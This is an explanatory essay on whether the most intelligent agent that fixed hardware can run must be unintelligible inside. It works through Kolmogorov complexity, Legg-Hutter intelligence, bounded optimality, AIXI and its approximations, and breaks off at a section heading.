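# Must the Most Intelligent Agent on Fixed Hardware Be Unintelligible Inside?

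## What exactly is being claimed?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Theorists can write down in a few lines of mathematics what a perfect agent would do with unlimited time and memory. Real agents run on machines with limits, so the question is which program would make the best agent on a particular computer, and whether a person who opened that program could understand how it works. This question belongs partly to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and can do, and partly to the theory of computation.

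In *Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*, a 2024 list of contrarian opinions on the forum LessWrong, Cole Wyeth claimed that the most intelligent agent that fixed hardware can run has "completely unintelligible cognitive structures" and source code "indistinguishable from white noise". He accepted that elegant specifications of intelligent behaviour exist and can still be practical. He gave no proof of his claim. He meant the list to prompt thought and did not argue for its items in full, though he offered to bet on any of them that someone could state formally.

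The claim grew out of a defence of AIXI, an ideal agent that can be defined in one equation but that no computer can run. Wyeth thinks the philosophical objections to AIXI have fairly intuitive fixes, and that direct approximations of it fail only because they need too much computation. He concedes that in practice direct approximations will lose to less faithful ones and even to unprincipled heuristics. But he thinks it is unfair to hold this against the theory because, in his view, the winning program on a real machine looks nothing like its specification.

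Wyeth also thinks the claim explains why the learning algorithm that people write for a neural network is short, while the trained model it produces from data is a huge array of numbers that he calls "terrifyingly complex". He concludes that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand, is doomed. But nobody has shown that today's networks are the best programs for the chips they run on, so his conclusion also requires that they already share whatever makes the best program unintelligible, a premise he does not supply.

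### Three claims in one sentence

Wyeth's sentence combines three claims: that short specifications of intelligence exist and stay practical (elegance), that people cannot understand the best agent on fixed hardware (unintelligibility), and that this agent's code looks random (noise). He links the last two with "in fact", as if noise were a stronger degree of unintelligibility. Small examples show that each of the three claims could be true without the others.

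*Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which someone tosses two coins each round, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The goal is easy to specify, and with fair coins the best program is also easy to read. It always guesses one head, which is right half the time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, proves something similar for a less trivial case. The agent has a stock of decision rules, each with a known running time and a known quality, and must act by a fixed deadline. The best program is the single rule of highest quality that finishes in time. However, the proof covers only the choice among rules. It treats each rule as a black box, which could contain a large neural network.

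A system can be unintelligible without looking random, and the reverse is also true. If someone takes a trained network that nobody understands and stores each of its numbers twice in a row, a simple test will detect the repetition, but the network will be no easier to understand. If a programmer writes a clean sorting routine and runs the file through a good compressor, the result looks close to random, but anyone with the decompressor can recover the clean routine.

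The best agent could also be opaque in a world without elegant specifications, where intelligence was a collection of unrelated tricks. Even when the purpose is clear, the best method may not be. Russell and Subramanian cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students, and they agree with him that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

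The word "practical" matters in the elegance claim because an elegant theory may not yield a good working method. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, reported that attempts to turn universal theories such as AIXI into working methods had produced "a mere shadow" of the originals. A comment under Wyeth's post offers a better candidate for something both elegant and practical, the usual training objective for language models. The model predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word), and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, addresses the same prediction problem. The elegance and practicality here belong to the training objective, which specifies what the model should do well but not how it should do it.

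### What it means for code to look like noise

White noise is a signal in which no value carries information about any other. For a string of bits, the exact counterpart is a matter of description length. Compare these two strings:

01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000111010110010011110001011

Now extend both to a million bits, the upper one by repeating "01" and the lower one by tossing a coin. One line of code prints the alternating string. For the coin-toss string there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x expresses the difference as a number:

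$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here p is a program written in bits, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, the computer that runs p. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. Using a different reference machine changes K(x) by at most the length of a translator from one machine to the other, and that length does not depend on x.

Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n bits by more than ten bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits. Programs are strings too, and *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proves that as programs get longer, the share of them that implement some much more compact algorithm tends to zero. This result applies to programs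 picked at random, nearly all of which do nothing useful. The best agent is far from a random pick, so counting alone cannot show that it is incompressible.

"Indistinguishable" is also weaker than "incompressible". The binary digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, even though a short program can print them. As Legg and Hutter point out, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes any set of tests people choose, and no program can compute K to determine which sequences are compressible. Wyeth's phrase may therefore mean that the best agent's code has no description much shorter than itself, or only that no test people could run would reveal a pattern in it.

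### Most intelligent, by what measure?

A reader of the post asked what "most intelligent agent" meant, whether the claim needed a fixed set of tasks, and whether the input and output channels were fixed along with the hardware. Wyeth replied that the channels were fixed, and tentatively suggested Legg-Hutter intelligence as the measure.

Russell and Subramanian's terms make the hardware part of the claim exact. An architecture is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes a program, the program's current internal state and the latest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. If the program has not reached a decision within the step, the action may be to do nothing. An agent program is any program that the architecture can run. The agent function is the resulting behaviour, a mapping from histories of observations to actions.

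Intelligence in Wyeth's sense depends on an agent's behaviour, and many programs can produce the same behaviour while differing in legibility. If a top-scoring program leaves a kilobyte of memory unused, filling that kilobyte with zeros gives another top-scoring program with an obvious pattern in it. So "its source code" may not refer to a single text. A careful version of the claim would have to cover every program tied for the top score, or at least the typical ones.

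Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
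- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. It sets the weight 2 to the power −K(μ), which halves with every extra bit, so that an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

The sum favors agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess computer, does superbly in one environment and badly in nearly all others, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. Wyeth likewise remarks that a program good only at chess is not the kind of thing he has in mind.

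The formula does not refer to the agent's internal workings. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, so legibility does not directly affect the score. They also deliberately left out hardware. They argued that mentioning limits on computation in the definition is superfluous if the limits are unavoidable and a mistake if they are avoidable. In their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Without any limit on computation, AIXI, which has a short definition, scores highest. The unintelligibility claim therefore depends on the hardware being fixed. For the claim to hold, limited time and memory must turn a short definition into an opaque program.

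Which agent counts as the most intelligent can depend on the measure. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can reorder agents, though they expect the effect to be minor among highly intelligent ones as long as the machine is simple. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects that justification. Wyeth was unsure how much the goal matters. If it matters little, his claim should hold for the best program under any sensible weighting, not just under one formula.

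The reader who had asked the questions eventually agreed with confidence, except where the computing budget is extremely small relative to the input and output, or where the goal is trivial. The two-coin game shows why the second exception is necessary. The reader also found it odd that the hardware's channels determine which environments count. But the definition needs fixed channels anyway, because the agent and the environment exchange symbols from finite sets.

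### Too long, without pattern, or without parts

People call a program unintelligible for different reasons, and the least serious is that it is long. A telephone directory is too long for anyone to hold in mind, but it is otherwise easy to understand, because the names are in alphabetical order and each line makes sense without the others. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a model can be unintelligible in this way too, since nobody can work through a very large number of simple rules in their head. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used the word "simulatability" for transparency of the whole model at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the idea by limiting the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow an entire tree from input to output.

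A program may instead lack pattern. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) equate structure with compressibility, so a system has structure if one can describe the process behind it in fewer bits than the observations of it. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have learned structure from the world. This is compatible with the noise claim, because a network can compactly describe the regularities in its data and still have no shorter description itself, just as a well-compressed file does not compress again.

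The third reason is that a program may have no parts that anyone can explain separately. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives a tiny example, a network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output, for a total of 37 nodes and 336 connections. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the wiring does not show where one function stops and another begins. Any subset of the connections might be a meaningful part, and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹ subsets. The size of that number is only weak evidence that the network is hard to explain, since an ordinary program of 336 lines has just as many subsets of lines. Programmers never search through those subsets, because the layout of the text shows the divisions, while the dense network has no such layout.

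*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports the same problem in larger networks, which do not divide naturally into neurons, layers or attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text). Other divisions may still work. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that researchers have confused a lack of specialised neurons with a lack of modules in the computation. It tests subspaces, which are sets of directions in the network's activity that can involve many neurons. Two subspaces count as modules if disabling either one damages its own computation but not the other's. A finding that a network has no parts therefore applies only to the ways of dividing it that researchers have tried.

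The lack of separable parts matters most to Wyeth's claim. A program is legible if people can divide it into parts, explain each part, and use the explanation to predict what the program does. It is unintelligible if they could not do this with any realistic effort, so a long or unfamiliar program is not necessarily unintelligible. In his reply, Wyeth allowed for one separable part. He supposed that a designer could give the agent's goals their own module, build the rest uniformly to serve it, and do about as well as possible, though the same performance might need a somewhat larger computer. His "completely unintelligible" describes the best program, and a program slightly below it might have at least one readable component.

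Many people who study neural networks expect the opposite. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) states this view as a conjecture, credited to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence if its implicit knowledge stays within some class of explanatory complexity. The conjecture rests on the idea that a model solves a task by exploiting regularities, which often match the concepts people use to understand the same task. Wyeth's claim and the conjecture could both be true if the best agent's knowledge lies outside that class of complexity.

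## What does it mean to be the best agent a machine can run?

Wyeth's claim is about the best program for a fixed machine, so it needs a standard of "best" that some program on that machine can meet. Russell and Subramanian proposed one in 1995, called bounded optimality, because they found three older standards of rationality unworkable. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better on the tasks it faces.

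Perfect rationality requires an agent to take, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Working out the best action takes time, so outside trivial environments no real agent is perfectly rational. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program can achieve this by searching every line of play to the end, but Russell and Subramanian remark that this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time.

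Metalevel rationality, an idea traced to the statistician I. J. Good, takes into account the time an agent spends thinking. For each decision, the agent must find the best combination of a computation and an action. A chess program that met this standard would examine only the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find before time runs out. But choosing which lines to examine is also a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, and the standard ignores the time it takes.

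These standards all judge single decisions, and there may be no program that meets them in every decision. Designers choose a program, which produces all of an agent's actions and thoughts, so Russell and Subramanian compare whole programs. The best program may play a bad move in some position if every change that would fix the move does more harm elsewhere. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) goes further, arguing that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a limited agent, because it amounts to asking what to do when you can't calculate what to do. In Russell's view, one can only ask which configuration of the agent does best on average.

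*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) distinguishes two ways of making limited reasoning precise. One adds a penalty for using resources to the agent's objective, and the other looks for the best solution in a restricted class. Bounded optimality takes the second approach, with the class restricted to programs that the machine can run. AIXI takes neither approach, since its ideal policy, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, maximises expected reward without accounting for the agent's own computation.

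### The definition

Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

M is the architecture, and 𝓛_M is the set of all programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V is the expected utility when M runs program l in an environment drawn from **E**, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not represent it, so a person who inspected the best program might find no statement of its goal.

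A best program always exists on a machine with finite memory, because the machine can run only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. Eight megabytes is 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, and each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power 2²⁶ possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify it.

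Russell expects the best agent to be one program or a small class of equivalent ones. But the class could be enormous, because each unused bit of memory doubles its size. The definition doesn't specify what the best program looks like inside. To find out, Russell and Subramanian had to restrict the machine until they could solve the problem.

### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Their restricted machine runs decision rules one after another. Each rule takes a known time and has a known quality, which is the average reward of the action it recommends. When the deadline arrives, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. If the deadline is known in advance, a single rule is always enough. Running several can help when the deadline is uncertain, because a quick, poor rule can provide a fallback while a slower one runs.

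In their example, rule 1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Suppose the program runs all three in order. Rule 1 finishes at 2 seconds and rule 2 at 7 seconds. Rule 3 would finish at 14 seconds, which is always too late. With probability 0.5 the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and the agent earns 0.2, and with probability 0.3 it falls after 7 seconds and the agent earns 0.5. If it falls before 2 seconds, the agent earns nothing. The expected score is

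$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

Rule 2 alone finishes at 5 seconds, so it earns 0.5 half the time and also scores 0.25. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence always runs its rules in order of increasing quality, which leaves seven sequences to compare:

| Rules in the program | Rules that can finish in time | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rule 1 at 2 s | 0.16 |
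| 2 | rule 2 at 5 s | 0.25 |
| 3 | rule 3 at 7 s | 0.21 |
| 1, 2 | rule 1 at 2 s, rule 2 at 7 s | 0.25 |
| 1, 3 | rule 1 at 2 s, rule 3 at 9 s | 0.21 |
| 2, 3 | rule 2 at 5 s | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3 | rule 1 at 2 s, rule 2 at 7 s | 0.25 |

Four of the seven tie for first place. The tie between rule 2 alone and rules 1 and 2 together is a coincidence of the numbers. The longer program has a fallback from 2 seconds onwards but gets its better answer two seconds later than the shorter one. If rule 1 had a quality of 0.21, the longer program would win.

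The programs "1, 2" and "1, 2, 3" would still tie after such a change, because they always do the same thing. The third rule never produces an answer. Russell and Subramanian note that a designer can delete such rules without lowering the score, but the definition does not require it, so an optimal program can contain parts that serve no purpose.

One line describes each winning sequence, and a short calculation explains its score, but the rules in the sequence remain black boxes. In Russell and Subramanian's main application, a simulated machine reads postcodes and sorts mail. Its available rules are 40 neural networks, with the slower ones more accurate, and a rule that immediately rejects a letter. An existing system used a single network on a chip. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network without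 using more computing power.

So a readable plan made of several networks can beat one network. However, the paper covers only programs of this form, so the readable top level comes from that restriction and not from optimality. One problem it leaves open is the case where one process can use the results of another. If rule 3 could reuse half of rule 2's work, it might finish in time, and the best program might no longer divide cleanly into rules.

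### Inelegant but readable

Russell and Subramanian expected the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane" and thought learning would play a large part in finding them. They credit Dennett with the remark that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, but the wording is theirs. Dennett's example in *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986) is a twelve-year fellowship, not PhD admissions. He imagines that a philosophy department has to award it and receives 250,000 applications, and that reading them all would bankrupt the fund.

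Dennett's colleagues tended to settle on a three-step procedure. The department discards most applications by a quick test such as grade average or the weight of the dossier, draws lots to reduce the rest to 50 or 100, and has a committee read those and vote. This procedure will probably miss the best candidate, but it is easy to understand. Dennett's case therefore supports the idea that time limits make good procedures inelegant, but not the idea that time limits make good procedures unintelligible.

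Dennett's lecture raises a different difficulty for Wyeth's claim. He doubts that such design problems have a single stable solution, and he notes that designers who call a procedure optimal often mean only that they could find nothing better within their limits. People can also choose which limits to treat as fixed. Bounded optimality stipulates the architecture, but anyone applying Wyeth's claim to a real computer has to decide, for example, whether an external disk belongs to the machine, and the best program may depend on the answer.

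### What a faster machine buys

Russell and Subramanian thought that strict bounded optimality might be too demanding to yield many general results. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually ignore constant factors. They care whether the time to sort a list of n items grows like n² or like n log n, but not whether one version runs twice as fast as another. Asymptotic bounded optimality makes the same allowance for agents. A program l has this property if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

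$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\geq\; V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

V\* is a program's worst score across environments of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster or given k times as much memory. The program may lose to its rivals on equal hardware. It only has to match them in all sufficiently complex environments when it runs on kM and they run on M, and the same k must work against every rival.

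This allowance makes it possible to build a "universal program" that handles many kinds of deadline. It runs one program designed for a deadline of 1 second, then one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose a rival acts at time t. The first deadline that is at least t is less than 2t, and the earlier ones add up to less than that deadline. The universal program therefore needs less than 4t to reach an answer at least as good, and on a machine four times as fast it has that answer before t. If its component programs also need faster machines to match their rivals, the total speedup required is four times theirs.

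With the three rules above, the universal program does nothing for the first deadline, runs rule 1 for each of the next two, and then runs rule 3. On the original machine, rule 3 would finish at 11 seconds, too late to help, and the program scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best. On a machine four times as fast, rule 3 finishes at 2.75 seconds and the score rises to about 0.55, but the best sequence on that machine scores about 0.58.

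Fixed hardware removes the allowance, so under Wyeth's claim a program that needs a faster machine to match the best is not the best, however clear its design. Which program is strictly best can also depend on small details of the machine. In the three-rule example, rule 3 alone overtakes rule 2 once the machine is more than 20% faster. Russell and Subramanian speculated that designs that are only asymptotically optimal would stay the same over a wide range of speeds, provided the machine was neither very small nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions.

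Universal programs can also be components of a larger system, where one program's output becomes another's input. The designer must then divide the available time among the components. If the system is a tree with a limit on how many branches meet at one point, the work of finding the best division grows in proportion to the size of the system. The result is optimal only among ways of combining those components, so a program without those boundaries might still be better.

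All this suggests that a legible program might need only a constant factor more hardware to match an opaque one, which would be a much milder conclusion than Wyeth's. The theory does not prove it, because a universal program has a readable schedule, but its components are whatever programs do well at each deadline, and those may be impossible to read.

### Best at what?

The definition lets the designer choose the tasks, and that choice can determine whether the best program is readable. In Wyeth's tentative measure, Legg-Hutter intelligence, the weight of each environment depends on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any policy, or rule for choosing actions, that a computer can follow, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. This holds even for a policy of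 doing nothing.

To build such a measure, Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary mixture of environments and add one designed around the favoured policy. The added environment behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. They give this environment a large weight and the ordinary mixture a very small one. An agent that maximises its expected reward will then keep doing nothing unless the reward it expects from doing so is below a small threshold, ε.

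Requiring that the rigged reference machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other with short translation programs would not exclude all such measures. When ε is 1/1,000, the rigged machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The program for the other direction is longer, mainly because it must describe the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and ε, but a policy of doing nothing has a very short description. Leike and Hutter consider these rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They cite Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the stable ranking he was looking for does not exist.

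This refutes Wyeth's claim if the claim is meant to hold for every measure. A program on a fixed machine can't score higher than the best of all policies. So if doing nothing scores within a tiny margin of that maximum, it is at least that close to the best program on the machine, and a program that does nothing is easy to read. An opaque program might still score slightly higher. But if the agent has a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter can choose the measure so that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour, and then a one-line program is among the best the machine can run.

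They also construct a measure under which all agents with a given finite lifetime tie, so none is the most intelligent. Its reference machine in effect scrambles the agent's actions with a random string before the environment receives them, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. Under another measure, AIXI scores close to zero while agents that take a different first action score close to the maximum. That measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards every other first action.

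Other measures based on program length can have the same weakness. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. According to *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a key quantity in his formal definition depends heavily on the programming language chosen as the reference. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) avoids reference machines by scoring a system on a finite list of weighted tasks. The choice of tasks and weights is explicit, but it matters just as much, because a trivial program gets the top score if one trivial task has nearly all the weight.

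Asymptotic optimality, which is distinct from asymptotic bounded optimality, does not depend on a reference machine. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero in every computable environment, and strongly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall itself does. Leike and Hutter listed the strong version as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent with a bounded planning horizon can achieve it.

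Meeting this standard requires dangerous amounts of exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under a technical assumption, that even a weakly optimal agent must keep trying every computable policy, for stretches of any length. The standard also cannot identify the best agent on fixed hardware, because every program the machine can run fails it. A machine with finite memory that keeps receiving the same input must eventually repeat itself, so it will keep making mistakes in an environment that rewards it for reproducing a suitable computable sequence that never settles into a cycle.

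The claim is more plausible for measures that spread their weight over many tasks on which short, fixed rules do badly. Such measures need not favour simple environments, as Legg and Hutter's does. Even *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which rejects Occam's razor as a reason for favouring them, welcomes the idea of judging an agent across a wide range of environments. The tasks must also be hard for the particular machine. A short, readable program can play perfect noughts and crosses on a laptop by searching every line of play. The same search would be hopeless for chess on the 8-megabyte computer, so the best program there must use another method.

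## Do elegant specifications of intelligence survive limits on computation?

AIXI extends the exhaustive search of a perfect noughts-and-crosses program to every environment that a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and he and several other researchers have tried to adapt it to real machines. Their attempts show how much of its elegance remains when time and memory are limited.

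### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to predict its environment. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is the share of the total weight held by programs that print 0 next. When the symbol arrives, the method discards every program that printed something else.

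Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101 and only three programs fit it. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, a 15-bit program switches to printing 1s after five repeats, and a 20-bit program prints a stored list that continues with a 1. Their weights are in the ratio 1,024 to 32 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 1,024/1,057, or about 97%. If it is 0, only the first program still fits.

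Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also give the method in an equivalent form, as a weighted average of prediction methods:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x)$$

Here ξ(x) is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the whole sequence x. The ν's are a list of prediction methods that includes every computable one, and each has a fixed positive weight w. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term. Taking negative logarithms gives

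$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 \nu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is Solomonoff induction's total log loss, the loss used to train language models. However long the sequence, this total exceeds that of any computable method by at most a constant. Wyeth and Hutter give 1/(i(i+1)) as an example of suitable weights, which makes the constant about 20 bits for the thousandth method on the list.

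No computer can calculate ξ, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol and no general procedure can identify them all. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it they still are.

### AIXI in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the action that AIXI takes in cycle k of a life of m cycles:

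$$a_k := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In each cycle the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. The letter q stands for a program that might be the environment, and U is the reference machine that runs it. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

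- The last sum takes one complete history of actions, observations and rewards, and adds up the weights of all environment programs that would produce it. Programs that contradict the agent's past contribute nothing.
- The square bracket is the total reward in that history from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the final cycle. They average over what the environment might send and assume that the agent will pick the best action at every later step.
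- The "argmax" picks the current action with the highest average.

AIXI takes the action with the highest average future reward across every computable environment that fits the past, giving simpler environments more weight. Suppose one cycle remains and three environment programs fit the past. A 10-bit program rewards pressing the left button, and two 12-bit programs reward pressing the right one. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of each of the others, so AIXI presses the left button, which has a total weight of 4 against 2 for the right. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. When many cycles remain, an action that reveals which environment is real can have the highest average reward because it improves all later choices.

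Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". At best, a computer can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's action that eventually stops changing, with no signal that it has stopped. Hutter allows that human intelligence may be messy and unintelligible, but sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour should not have a short description. He compares it to the rule z → z² + c, which generates endlessly intricate fractal images. The comparison also supports Wyeth, because a person who can easily read the rule still has to run it to find out what the image looks like.

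### AIXItl and the price of trying everything

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter says the best result he could hope for under a time limit would be an agent that uses at most t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other program within that limit. This is close to Wyeth's most intelligent agent. Hutter puts no limit on the length of the other programs and warns that such an agent might not exist.

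Hutter first tried limiting the environments by averaging only over environment programs of at most l bits that run within t steps. The resulting agent takes about 2ˡ times as long as a brute-force planner that already knows the environment, and it is only guaranteed to match such planners. Brute-force planners play chess very poorly when given a reasonable amount of time, so Hutter judged the agent useless even ignoring the factor of 2ˡ.

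He then searched over agents instead of environments. The new agent, AIXItl, runs every agent program of up to l bits for up to t steps and takes the best action that any of them produces. Deciding which action is best would require the expected reward under ξ, which no computer can calculate. So each program must output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. A program that always printed an enormous estimate would then win every cycle, and AIXItl uses proofs to exclude such programs. It works as follows:

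1. Go through every string of a chosen length, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its expected reward.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs. If a program has not answered within t steps, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Each cycle takes time of order t × 2ˡ. For l = 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes or a couple of lines of code, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. If each program ran for a microsecond, choosing one action would take about 10²⁹⁵ seconds, whereas the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The one-time search for proofs at the start takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

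A fixed machine could run AIXItl with smaller limits on the length and running time of candidate programs. If it can execute 10¹⁸ steps per cycle and gives each candidate a million steps, it can cover programs of about 40 bits, or five characters of text, not counting the search for proofs. The same machine could run a single program billions of times longer, so AIXItl would perform worse than almost any competent program that people wrote for it.

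Hutter's optimality theorem is also weaker than it may sound. He proved that AIXItl's estimate of its reward is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates. A program might choose excellent actions but be unable to justify them with a high estimate in the time available, or it might never overestimate even though no proof of this exists. The programs must also be able to take over from one another, and Hutter notes that continuing another player's game of chess is usually hard.

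### The fastest algorithm, apart from a constant

The computational overhead need not be a factor of 2ˡ in every cycle. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter starts from an exact but possibly very slow program p\* for some problem and constructs an algorithm that solves it almost as fast as any program that provably solves the same problem. This algorithm searches through proofs rather than programs, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) points out.

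*An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* describes how it works. The algorithm goes through proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p always gives the same output as p\*, and that p finishes within a time bound, the algorithm adds p to a list. It runs the program on the list that has the smallest time bound for the current input. For every program p with such a proof, the total running time on an input x satisfies

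$$\text{time}(x) \;\leq\; 5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here t_p(x) bounds p's running time, and time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to compute that bound. The constants c_p and d_p depend on p but not on x.

Suppose a clever program would finish in one second, and the shortest proof that it is correct and fast is 1,000 bits long. The factor of 5 adds only four seconds. But the search has to go through about 10³⁰¹ strings before it reaches the proof, and c_p includes that work. The constant is negligible only for inputs on which the clever program runs for far more than 10³⁰¹ steps. No real machine will ever finish such a run, and a proof about a useful program would probably be much longer than 1,000 bits.

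The paper also proves that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest that provably solve it. This holds because attaching the same search procedure to the problem's shortest specification adds only a fixed number of bits. So if constants are ignored, requiring elegance slows a program by at most a factor of about five, but on fixed hardware the constants make up nearly all of the running time.

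Without such a search, a short program can be much slower than a longer one that does the same job. Hutter gives computing the digits of π as an example. The mathematician Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. Hutter's theorem avoids this difficulty by considering only programs whose time bounds are provable and quick to compute.

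### A version that runs

Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. In 2012 Hutter called it the most powerful systematic approximation so far. They replaced both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts. They replaced the average over all environment programs with context tree weighting, a data-compression method that averages over predictors that look only at a limited number of recent symbols. They replaced the average over all possible futures with a search method from computer Go, which simulates a sample of futures and concentrates on actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.

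The same agent learned noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker), a version of Pacman and several other small tasks by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter charts its average reward per cycle against the best possible, over up to a million cycles. He found Pacman the most impressive case, and named long-term memory and smarter planning as improvements still to make. He wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn the hundreds of other arcade games of the 1980s in the same way.

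This is a better result than the "mere shadow" that Legg described in 2008, but the agent gained its speed by giving up universality. A predictor that uses only recent symbols cannot express a rule that depends on the distant past or requires a long calculation. More computing power alone would not turn this agent into AIXI. People can understand both of its components, but nobody has shown that it is the best program for the hardware it runs on.

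### Specifying an agent inside its world

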